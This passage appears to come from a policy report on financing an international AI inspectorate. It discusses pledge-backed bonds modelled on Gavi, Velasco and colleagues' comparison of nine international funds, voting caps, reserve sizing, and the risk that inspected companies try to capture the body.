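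Another of its options, bonds backed by government pledges, could be more useful for oversight. Some governments have made legally binding pledges to pay for vaccines over 10 to 20 years. A financing body sells bonds backed by those pledges so that the vaccine alliance Gavi can spend the money early, and the governments' later payments go to the bondholders. This almost doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. An AI agency could use such bonds to build computing facilities at the start. They would also make withdrawal more awkward, because a government that stopped paying would break a promise to investors as well as to an inspectorate. But money spent early is not available later, so bonds would be a poor way to pay permanent staff.

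Velasco and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and elsewhere, compared nine international funds to find lessons for building AI capacity in poorer countries. They looked for features shared by successful funds in different fields, and they describe the results as hypotheses that need testing. Of the nine, only the Adaptation Fund started with an automatic levy, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether levies work better than contributions.

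Several of their recommendations would still suit an inspectorate: capping each contributor's share of the votes at 20 percent, setting funding for three to five years at a time, and keeping a reserve equal to 12 months of planned spending. An agency with a $500 million budget would need a $500 million reserve, which would cover a 40 percent fall in income for two and a half years, compared with one year for the reserve discussed earlier. Building the larger reserve would be expensive, though a high starting levy like the Coal and Steel Community's could provide part of it.

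The voting limit would prevent a country from controlling inspections simply by being the main source of money. A country whose companies paid 80 percent of an AI levy would still have only a fifth of the votes, though it might refuse to join on those terms. Velasco and colleagues warn that funds with few donors tend to change their agendas to suit those donors, and that companies with seats on a fund's board can serve their own interests. These risks are probably greater for oversight, because a company under inspection has reasons to weaken it, whereas a country that receives money to train engineers will usually welcome and defend the programme.
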